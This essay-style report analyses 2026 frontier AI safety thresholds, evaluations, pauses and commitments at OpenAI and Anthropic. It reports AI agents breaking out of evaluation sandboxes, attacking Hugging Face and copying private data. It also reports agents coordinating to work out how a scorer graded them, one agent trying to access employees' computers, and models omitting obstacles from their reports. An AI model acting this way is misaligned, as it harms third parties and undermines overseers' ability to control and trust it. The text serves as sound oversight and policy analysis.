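This pattern arises partly because developers can read everything an agent writes in a training run but may have promised not to inspect their customers' private sessions. A developer could therefore have more incidents after release than before and still publish mostly the earlier ones. These cases show that serious harm can happen before release, but they don't show that most of it does.

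A check at release is still the right way to catch some dangers, such as amateurs using a model to make a weapon, because they can do little with the model until they have access to it. But theft by a hostile state, or a model that acts against its developer, can cause harm as soon as the model exists and somebody runs it, so one threshold at release can't cover all of these dangers.

An earlier check carries its own risk, because developers have to run a model to find out whether it is safe to run. Larger budgets, better tools and fewer refusals help capability tests reveal what a model can do, but in July they also helped a model do damage. Milder tests would be safer, but developers would learn less from them.

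Developers should decide how to contain a test before they know its result. They can estimate how capable the new model might be from the previous model's scores and from scores earlier in training, add a margin, and choose a sandbox for that level. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown security flaws in it, so the sandbox can't be the only protection.

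Developers can also monitor agents during a test. OpenAI used software to read models' written reasoning during much of its training and internal coding work, but not during these evaluations. The company says the current version of that software would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible because many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but this was the version as of August, after OpenAI had studied the attack. An alert is also useful only if somebody acts on it. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all tool-using training and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

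### Whether these models represent released products

One objection to drawing conclusions from July is that OpenAI tested the models in a form nobody sells. They ran without a product's standard instructions, software and safety filters, on tasks that were often impossible. OpenAI supports this objection with a test it built after the attack, which measures how readily a model compromises the surrounding systems during ExploitGym exercises. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's usual scaffold and instructions.

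This is good evidence against treating July's attack rates as predictions about ChatGPT. But a hundredfold fall may still leave many attacks. If an unprotected model attacked in half of its runs, the protected one would attack in one run out of 200, or 100 out of 20,000. In July, a single agent's note was enough to start a message board that hundreds of others then used. OpenAI also says only that the rate *can* fall this much, not how much it falls for a typical model or task.

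The July agents also included GPT-5.6 Sol, which did become a product. Greenblatt estimates that it accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. Sol agents reproduced one of the exploits and copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. The 5% share depends partly on how many agents of each kind OpenAI launched and which exercises they had, so it doesn't show that Sol was less inclined to attack than the research model.

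The objection does not weaken the claim that harm can occur before release, because a badly set-up test of an unprotected model can damage another company even if customers never use that model. For a developer deciding what to release, the attack is weak evidence of how the protected product would behave, but fairly strong evidence of what the model might do if the protection failed.

### Tests built from real incidents

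After pausing its long-horizon model, OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new tests. It reports that doing better on these tests led to safer behaviour once the model was back in use. But OpenAI gave no figures and did not compare the tests with any others, so it is unclear whether tests based on observed failures predict real behaviour better than invented ones do.

OpenAI also changed several things at once. It trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, added a monitor that follows the whole task, and let users see more of what the model was doing. Any of these changes could explain why the model behaved better. OpenAI said on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention since restoring access several weeks earlier. This is encouraging, but it covers a short period and a limited group of users.

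OpenAI checked the new monitor by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low severity. In one missed case, the model tried and failed to log in to other employees' computers for no good reason. OpenAI knew about these failures when it designed the safeguards, so the replay shows that it had addressed known problems but is much weaker evidence about new ones.

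A proper comparison would need two sets of tests, one built from incidents and one that researchers invented. A developer could run both on several models before deployment, then see which better predicted how often each model misbehaved in monitored use.

The limited evidence suggests that modeling a test on a real incident isn't enough to set a reliable safety threshold. OpenAI's test with a planted target and AISI's simulated supply-chain attack were both based on real incidents, but they ranked Sol and Astra in opposite order.

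A test based on an incident can also easily copy the wrong feature of it. OpenAI's planted target held a copy of the answer, but if METR is right about the motive, many of the agents in the July incident already had the answer and were trying to learn how the scorer worked. Such an agent might ignore the planted answer and attack something else. Sol often attacked the target, so the test does capture part of the problem, but Astra's clean record may be weaker evidence against a repeat of the July incident than it seems.

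The long-horizon incidents would have been a useful trial of the method because OpenAI learned about them before the July attack. A test based on the GitHub post would probably have detected a single agent's willingness to break out of its sandbox but missed the cooperation between agents, because that incident involved only one agent. OpenAI's two accounts do not include the research model's score on any such test.

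Incident-based tests are still useful because nobody can dismiss the situation as far-fetched, and a developer has little excuse for not testing for a repeat of its own accident. They are best at preventing repeats, though, and OpenAI warns that future incidents may not resemble this one. Training a model on these tests also makes a good score less informative, because the model may have learned only those cases. Developers would get a better idea of whether the improvement carries over to other cases if they kept some incidents out of training and used them only for testing.

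## What developers did when results came near a threshold

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI models reached or came close to several thresholds in the companies' safety policies. Acting on these results would take time and money, so the companies' decisions are some evidence of how much the thresholds constrain them.

### What the companies promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly define their thresholds in words rather than test scores. According to METR's comparison of company policies, OpenAI calls an ability *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind that has no ready precedent. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets each threshold at the smallest set of abilities the model would need to cause harm in that way.

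80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice and covers AI risk, describes Anthropic's threshold for AI research as the point where the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one.

| Developer | Danger | Threshold | Promised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI research | AI makes two years of progress possible in one | Strong protection against theft of the model, and monitoring of all AI development inside the company |
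| OpenAI | Cyberattacks (Critical) | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step | Safeguards during development, even if OpenAI plans no release |
| OpenAI | Cyberattacks and AI self-improvement (High) | Significantly increases existing risks of severe harm | Safeguards before release, and security controls during development |
| Google DeepMind | Cyberattacks, AI research and misalignment | Heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes measures against it | Security and deployment measures, with conditions for halting |

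The entries for Google DeepMind and OpenAI's High level follow the policy versions that METR compared in December 2025. Someone still has to decide which test results amount to a "significant" increase in risk. Microsoft defends similar wording in its own policy on the grounds that it leaves flexibility while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic, a developer of coding models, rely more on benchmark scores. A fixed score is harder to explain away afterwards, but the benchmark may become too easy as models improve.

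In that comparison, none of the three companies in the table lists autonomous replication as a separate danger, although ARC tested GPT-4 for it. Magic does list it, and Microsoft covers "advanced autonomy". Google DeepMind's thresholds for misalignment may partly cover it. But if an agent at OpenAI could copy itself to rented servers and earn enough to pay for them, that ability would cross a threshold only if it also contributed to a danger on OpenAI's list, such as cyberattacks.

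### When Anthropic's tests ran out

The simplest way to show that a model is below a threshold for AI research is to give it research tasks it can't do. Anthropic was running out of such tasks. According to a comment quoted in *wunan's shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, a system card described all the company's tests of AI research as close to *saturation*, the point where a model scores nearly as high as the test allows. Anthropic's heaviest users of AI reported a median doubling of their productivity. The commenter saw very little evidence in the system card against an imminent and dramatic acceleration of research.

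In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported this claim. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report broadly as METR's updated review anticipated.

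Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence, because its best task-based tests had saturated. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic also revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5.

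Without useful task scores, the company had to estimate how much faster its research was going. This estimate suits a threshold defined by the speed of progress, and it still works when models become too capable for a set of tasks to measure. But a developer needs scores from several new models to see that progress has become twice as fast, and by then the faster progress has been going on for some time.

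In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. It was less sure in the private version it gave METR, where its central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

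"Less than 2" correctly describes 1.97, but it would also describe 1.2, which would lead a reader to very different conclusions. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These views are compatible because an early-warning threshold should be low enough that models cross it while the danger is still some way off. The disagreement over the threshold matters because Anthropic had promised to have its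 protections ready by the time its models crossed it.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Their work was equivalent to that of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse the data. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

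METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single scale. METR estimated that Anthropic's models gained points 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic's threshold of 2 lies well inside that interval. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the true speed-up exceeds 2 is about 37% with the curve centred on 1.9, and about 56% with it centred on the middle of the interval. The test scores alone therefore give roughly even odds that the threshold was crossed. ARC Evals' example protocol would require a developer that wanted 95% confidence of being below the threshold to measure again or treat the threshold as crossed.

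METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It also had evidence from informal polls and interviews, in which staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

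Such self-reports deserve suspicion, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But even if the figure of 12 is accurate, research as a whole might be going only twice as fast. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged. All the work together then takes 0.45 + 0.55/12 of its former time, or about half. If AI made the same 55% only six times as fast, the overall speed-up would still be about 1.85. For the overall speed-up to go much beyond 2, AI has to take over more of the remaining work.

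Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes an Anthropic index that rates each part of the company's AI research from AL0 (no AI role) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the model does most of a task from a general instruction while a person oversees it. Claude reached AL4 for 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. The index doesn't measure speed, and the tasks Claude leads may not go any faster.

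METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

That 80% matters if AI itself has to produce the doubling, as 80,000 Hours' description of the threshold suggests. If progress is twice as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone has raised the speed by a factor of about 1.8. For AI alone to reach 2, overall progress would have to be about 2.25 times as fast. METR's range includes 2.25 too, but a developer could accept all of METR's figures and still dispute whether it had crossed the threshold.

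Faster progress also means that every other threshold needs a larger safety buffer. If ability doubled every two months instead of every four, a developer that tests every six months would have to lower its alarm threshold for a 16-hour danger level from 5.7 hours to two. To keep the 5.7-hour threshold, it would have to test every three months.

### The dispute over the estimate

The philosopher Toby Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, he estimates the speed-up at about 1.4 times. In the example of 10 points a year rising to 19, five of the 19 points would come from the larger run, and progress might continue at 14 points a year. 80,000 Hours considers Ord's objection the strongest criticism it has seen.

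If Mythos was only a single jump, as Ord reads it, later models should have gone back to improving at the old rate. METR had scores for unreleased models that finished training between July and October, and thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that these no longer fit a single jump. Including these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, whereas a return to the old rate should have lowered it. This is a good argument, but it depends on a handful of models from a few months, and any of them could have had a jump of its own.

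Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores are the only part of METR's reasoning that Anthropic didn't redact, and are not the main reason for METR's conclusion.

METR also got 1.4 in a separate calculation that included models from all developers. One explanation is that Anthropic had been behind its competitors and was partly catching up. Another is that it had tuned its earlier models less closely to the tests, which would make them look weaker than they were.

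| Source of the estimate | Speed-up |
|---|---:|
| Anthropic's public Risk Report, August 2026 | less than 2 |
| METR, from figures in the private version | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| METR, from test scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| METR, including other developers' models | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for the larger training run | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 |

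Some of these figures measure AI's contribution and others measure the total pace of progress, but nearly all are high enough to make it hard to confidently rule out having crossed the threshold. Even with an estimate of 1.4, a developer whose interval was as wide as METR's would have an upper bound slightly above 2.

The estimate may also be wrong about work that tests can't capture. The index covers tasks that are easy to grade, and METR's tests in November found models much weaker at tasks that needed research judgement. But the estimate could also err in the other direction. METR notes that scores on mathematics tests have not risen much faster than before, although AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

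Outsiders can't settle the dispute because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could state its general conclusions, disclose the redactions, and explain which findings depended on the redacted evidence.

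Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other companies how to achieve it and so increase the danger that worries METR, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive.

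The safety argument for the redactions is reasonable, since a recipe for faster AI research would help careless developers too. But Anthropic also had a financial interest in them, and the public cannot tell which passages it removed for which reason. People outside the two organisations have to rely on METR's judgement. METR's conclusion did go against what several informed people had expected, which provides a partial check. Ryan Greenblatt, who studies these risks, had forecast a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year and said that he had been seriously wrong. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced.

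### What Anthropic did next

METR published both reports on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, went further than METR's official view of the July models. She wrote that, based on the report and the wording of Anthropic's policy, the threshold now appeared to have been crossed. McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy and new safety and security steps.

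Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. It filed its registration statement on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic acknowledged in the latest version that it had crossed its own threshold, citing the pace of progress and what it expected from its next models. The company reportedly added only that it was evaluating the implications. This is 80,000 Hours' paraphrase, and the exact wording matters because an expectation about future models is a forecast, not a measurement.

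If the paraphrase is accurate, Anthropic accepted a conclusion that its tests could not have proved. It could have disputed it by citing the interval, Ord's calculation or the 20% of the acceleration that METR did not attribute to AI. But the acknowledgement came late for a warning. METR thought the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, so Anthropic may not have heeded the warning for about four months, while it finished training further models.

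According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic had planned to be able to resist the best-resourced hackers and to monitor all AI development inside the company by this point. Some of that monitoring was already in place in August, when a monitor screened every action by agents on the company's most-used internal platform. Neither measure requires slower research, so Anthropic could keep its promise in full while the acceleration that set off the warning continued.

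On 9 November, four days after METR's reports, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The next day it amended its IPO filing again and set a price range for its shares, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It disclosed about $901 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, including $70.7 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the latest quarter was about $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion.

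These commitments make a long halt very expensive, though not impossible. A company that stops training new models can still sell its existing ones, at least until competitors offer better ones. But thezvi interprets the October filing as showing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and notes the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On this reading, investors are paying for the same acceleration that the threshold was meant to warn about.

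### Promises that changed

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, releasing it as version 3.0. The version that METR reviewed in December 2025 required safeguards at each threshold and set conditions for halting both deployment and development. Transformer reported that the new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Anthropic would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

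The argument for this exception is that if one developer stops alone, the only effect may be that a less careful one takes the lead. Anthropic has applied similar reasoning to its chief executive's call in September for the industry to slow down. According to thezvi's interpretation of the October filing, the company will let in outside evaluators even if no other developer does, but it will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too.

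One objection is that companies in a close race seldom have a significant lead, so the promise stops applying when the pressure to skimp on safety is greatest. Each company can also excuse itself by pointing to the others. And a lead is hard to verify when developers keep their best models secret, as Anthropic did with Model 2. A promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate would have been easier to check, but a company that expected to be ruined by keeping it might well have broken it.

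Version 3.0 also added obligations. Anthropic now expects to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, with more thorough analysis than its system cards, and a separate road map of planned safety measures. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi admits he was wrong to be sceptical of these reports, because the August one contained a lot of information the company didn't have to disclose, some of it alarming.

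Anthropic disclosed that it had failed to notice an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter that screens for dangerous content, and retroactively raised its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A company can recognise that a model has crossed a threshold, add the safeguard its policy requires, and still be exposed for most of a year because the safeguard doesn't work as intended.

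In the August report, Anthropic also lists updated thresholds for AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous Risk Report. So the company revised its AI research threshold in the same six months that its models came close to or crossed it.

A company that can revise a threshold just before applying it has a conflict of interest, but the timing alone doesn't show that Anthropic moved the threshold to suit itself. Developers learn most about a bad definition when they try to apply it, and a threshold that depends on saturated tests needs replacing. Anthropic could make the revision easier to judge by also reporting how each new model would have done under the old wording.

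### What stopped work at OpenAI

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra had met the threshold. If it had waited for that conclusion, staff would have worked under the weaker controls for another 25 days. It made sense for OpenAI to act before it was certain in this case, because the Critical threshold requires safeguards during development.

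Two days after the conclusion, OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers. It restricted the model's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers and trained or filtered the public version to refuse advanced requests. OpenAI's policy does not rule out releasing a model that reaches its highest level. It requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, so the decision to release a model above the threshold depends on how well its safeguards work. AISI had bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards within hours.

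OpenAI's longest pauses followed incidents rather than test scores. After the attack on Hugging Face, it began a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* announcement. In September, after an agent in training got round a restriction on internet access, OpenAI paused other training and testing in which its most capable models used tools. It said it would resume this work once it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic also temporarily halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

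Developers pause more readily after an incident than after a test score, perhaps because an incident is harder to dispute. When agents have broken into another company, nobody can attribute the result to a poor scaffold or a wide confidence interval. But by then someone else has suffered the harm that thresholds were meant to prevent. The pauses also lasted only weeks, which was long enough to repair a sandbox or add a monitor, but probably not to find out why models attack things.

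The clearest case of a developer stopping a release because of test results is GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October but shelved it in September after internal alignment tests. It had no published numerical threshold, so it based the decision on its judgement of the behavioural results, against its immediate commercial interest. The case shows that a developer can act on such tests without a fixed number.

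Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI held its next models to the standard that GPT-6.1 Astra failed to meet, because it never gave a figure for that standard. OpenAI had faulted GPT-6.1 Astra partly for not telling users properly what it had done. But in November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, which both left known obstacles out of their reports more often than GPT-6 Astra did, though they may still have been much better than GPT-6.1 Astra.

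## Whether test results can justify restricting further development

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra without saying what test result would have allowed its release. An *if-then commitment* would remove that vagueness. The developer promises in advance that if a model has a certain ability, the developer will delay its release or further development until certain safeguards are in place. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, argued for it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

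Such a promise appeals partly because people can accept it without agreeing on how near the danger is. Those who expect it soon will get safeguards soon, while anyone who expects it late or never loses little beyond the cost of testing. The promise was easier to accept in 2024, when Karnofsky thought even the best models were not close to any proposed threshold. Keeping it costs money now that models at OpenAI and Anthropic have reached or come near several of those thresholds.

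A test result can justify a restriction in this way only if people can name the dangerous abilities in advance, tests detect them in time, the restriction lowers the risk, and the developer keeps to it.

### Naming the danger in advance

In Karnofsky's main example, the dangerous model can coach someone who has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. With its help, that person would have more than about a 10% chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. A developer that couldn't prevent such coaching, or the theft of the model, should not release the model or even store it.

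Nobody has an equally precise description of a model that escapes human control. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, still lists "clear, operationalizable red lines" for loss of control as something for researchers to work out. Developers may also fail to anticipate a danger at all. A developer writing thresholds in 2024 is unlikely to have anticipated hundreds of agents using a message board to work out how a scorer graded them.

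Karnofsky replies that foresight doesn't have to be perfect, because many different dangers call for the same safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft. This is a good argument for broad safeguards. Better monitoring, for example, would have helped in July even though nobody had predicted that attack. The argument is weaker for a halt, because a developer that stops training over a danger it can't describe doesn't know what it has to fix before resuming.

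### Detecting it in time

The ideal test of Karnofsky's example would be to give novices the model and a laboratory and see whether they produce the weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so he describes several cheaper ones. Novices could attempt the hardest steps with a harmless substitute. Or a human expert could play the part of a future model, answering one group's questions over Slack while another group works alone. This would show where novices need help, though it wouldn't measure any model. Testers could then turn the expert's conversations into quick questions for real models.

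Most tests in 2024 were cheap and set tasks strictly easier than the dangerous one, so a model that did badly on them was unlikely to give good advice on weapons. When a model does well, such a test can't show whether it could give that advice. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several companies reached this point in 2025. Their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

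These companies acted when they couldn't show that the model lacked the ability, which is a stricter condition than the model having it. This was practical because they responded mainly by adding safeguards to a product. Halting development under the same condition would be far more demanding. Karnofsky accepts that it will probably never be possible to rule out a dangerous ability completely. A developer that halted whenever any doubt remained would therefore never train another model, so someone has to decide how much doubt is tolerable.

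Tests of what models are inclined to do are in a worse state. Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model safer or taught it to game the benchmarks.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management*, argues that AI companies should adopt risk management while the science is still immature and improve it over time, as they do with their products, because waiting for mature methods would take too long. This seems right for the methods themselves. METR replaced its first suite of tasks when they became too easy, and nobody came to harm. But a developer can't learn from repeated errors if the first one is a catastrophe. Three months earlier, Karnofsky had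 warned against assuming that if-then commitments would be ready to contain extremely dangerous abilities if those abilities arrived within a few years.

### Whether a restriction lowers the risk

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024) that safety depends mostly on the setting in which people use a model. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the email is for marketing or fraud. The harmful part may be a link that the sender adds afterwards, which the recipient's spam filter may be best placed to stop. On this view, tests are useful for helping others prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do, but restricting the model does little.

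The argument is strongest for misuse that combines harmless-looking requests, and weaker for an agent that breaks out of a test, because the developer controls both the model and the test setting. But even the people who worry most about such agents accept part of it. Apollo Research says that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model, such as whether its monitors cover every use. If so, the same test result could justify a halt at a company with poor monitoring, but only a few precautions at one with good monitoring.

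Rivals also limit what a restriction achieves. The *Singapore Consensus* estimates that models with published weights are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. If one company withholds a model that is good at hacking, similar abilities will probably be free to download within about a year. That delay is valuable if defenders use it to repair flaws before attackers can exploit them. The same document reports that new models raised the number of flaws people found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

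The economics of a pause fit into one inequality. A pause is worthwhile if

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability that going ahead causes a catastrophe, r is the share of that risk the pause removes, L is the loss from the catastrophe and C is the cost of the pause. Suppose a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a six-month pause, and p is 0.5% after testing. If the pause removes half the risk, its benefit is 2.5 times its cost. If rivals carry on and it removes only a tenth, its benefit is half its cost. And if a less careful rival takes the lead, r may be negative. The test result is the same in all three cases.

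People also start from very different values of p. Paul Christiano, who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but speaks for himself, thinks building AI as fast and easily as possible would bring roughly a 50% chance of an AI takeover. With that p and the same ratio of losses, a pause that removed only 0.2% of the risk would break even. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, accordingly thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later. Someone who puts p at one in 100,000 would reject the pause even if it removed all the risk. Test results change the decision mainly for people whose p lies between these two values.

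Opponents of restriction put more weight on C and on rivals. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that AI developers use, has argued that predictions of doom scare people away from investment that would make AI safer. President Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing" and seems unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Nvidia would lose sales in a slowdown, but Huang's point about investment could still be right. Money and better models do support safety research, but they also speed up AI progress, and a developer that has to repair its sandbox needs time as well as money.

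The worry about rivals is more serious, but it is at least as strong an argument for restrictions shared by several developers as for no restrictions. A lead over rivals is also valuable for safety, because a country whose companies are nine months ahead can pause for three months more easily than one whose companies are level with their competitors.

### Whether the developer will keep to it

Karnofsky did not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He recommended that early promises include an escape clause in case someone who hadn't made the promise was close to building a more capable model. The first policies also gave companies other ways to avoid pausing. Under Google DeepMind's 2024 policy, if a model reached a threshold before its safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment "or implement additional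 protocols", such as more precise tests, so a developer could comply without ever pausing.

In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a post on the blog thezvi, Mowshowitz discusses a critic's list of Anthropic's recent choices. The list, by Nathan Calvin, includes the company's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of sacrifices the company has made for safety, including delaying Mythos and filtering biological content very aggressively. Mowshowitz accepts that these sacrifices were real. But the company chose them case by case, and an if-then commitment is supposed to bind it when it would rather choose differently.

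*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes holding developers to the promises they would have made years ago. It argues that in 2020 people would have agreed to pause development if a model showed apparent deception or misalignment. Models have since shown such behavior, and hardly anyone has paused.

An older threshold isn't automatically better than a newer one. A rule against anything that looks like deception would have halted development in 2023, when GPT-4 told a TaskRabbit worker that it had a vision impairment, although the model posed no serious danger. Since 2020, people have learned that such behaviour is common in fairly harmless systems, but they have also got used to it. A developer deciding whether to relax a threshold can easily mistake familiarity with the behaviour for evidence that it is harmless. It would help if people with nothing to gain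 from the release made that decision.

Karnofsky's own remedy was regulation. In September 2024 he sketched a timetable in which companies would experiment for one to two years, followed by industry standards and outside audits. Governments could begin to write mature practices into law, perhaps after about two years. By late 2026 outside assessment had begun and several governments had passed laws, though the laws mostly let companies set the thresholds.

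### Who bears the burden of proof

METR's interval for the speed-up at Anthropic ran from 1.5 to 2.8, which was too wide to show whether the company had crossed its threshold of 2. With evidence this uncertain, a decision about restricting development depends on whether critics have to prove that the company crossed the threshold or the company has to prove that it didn't.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. In September 2026, OpenAI went further and proposed that developers make safety cases before training runs. If tests failed to rule out a dangerous capability, the run would then stop unless the developer had another argument for its safety.

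A safety case written before training has to rest on a forecast of the new model's capabilities, because there is no model to test yet. If the developer's last model had a time horizon of 10 hours, and similar training runs have made horizons two to four times as long, the developer would have to argue that it can contain a model with a horizon of 40 hours. It would probably also have to specify when it will pause training to test the model and compare the result with the forecast. Testing during training is more useful than testing only at release, because an unexpectedly high score halfway through would show that the forecast behind the safety case was wrong.

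One danger is a burden so heavy that it amounts to a ban. If developers could argue only that a model is incapable of harm, hardly any leading developer could train a successor. But *Clear, Compelling Arguments* defines a safety case as applying to a system in a particular context, so a developer can also argue from its sandbox, its monitors and its limits on who uses the model. This largely answers Narayanan and Kapoor. The opposite danger is that developers write long, plausible documents that nobody qualified has the power to reject.

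*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that waits for strong evidence before it makes rules will favour whatever companies are already doing, particularly when the companies hold most of the evidence. Tobacco firms delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research. The paper therefore recommends rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document risks and report incidents, and argues that governments don't need proof of catastrophe to justify them.

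This argument is convincing for disclosure rules because they cost little if the danger turns out to be small. It is weaker for a halt, which would be expensive even then. The *International AI Safety Report* calls the general problem an evidence dilemma: rules made too early may entrench measures that don't work, while rules made too late leave people exposed to harm.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests preparing the restriction now and using it only if necessary. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the government to specify when automated AI research would pose severe risks. A company that passed that threshold would have incentives to move resources away from the riskiest research, and could spend them instead on making further automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers aren't certain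 that even this would do more good than harm. They recommend only preparations that people would have little reason to regret if the danger never came, such as funding technology that lets rivals verify each other's promises.

Moving resources from risky to safe research would cost a company less than stopping development, and customers would keep the models they have. But someone would have to tell the two kinds of research apart within a company, and a faster way of training models may serve both. The proposal also assumes there is still time to prepare, but Anthropic has reportedly acknowledged crossing its own threshold for AI research, and no government has yet defined such a threshold.

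### Outside evaluators inside the companies

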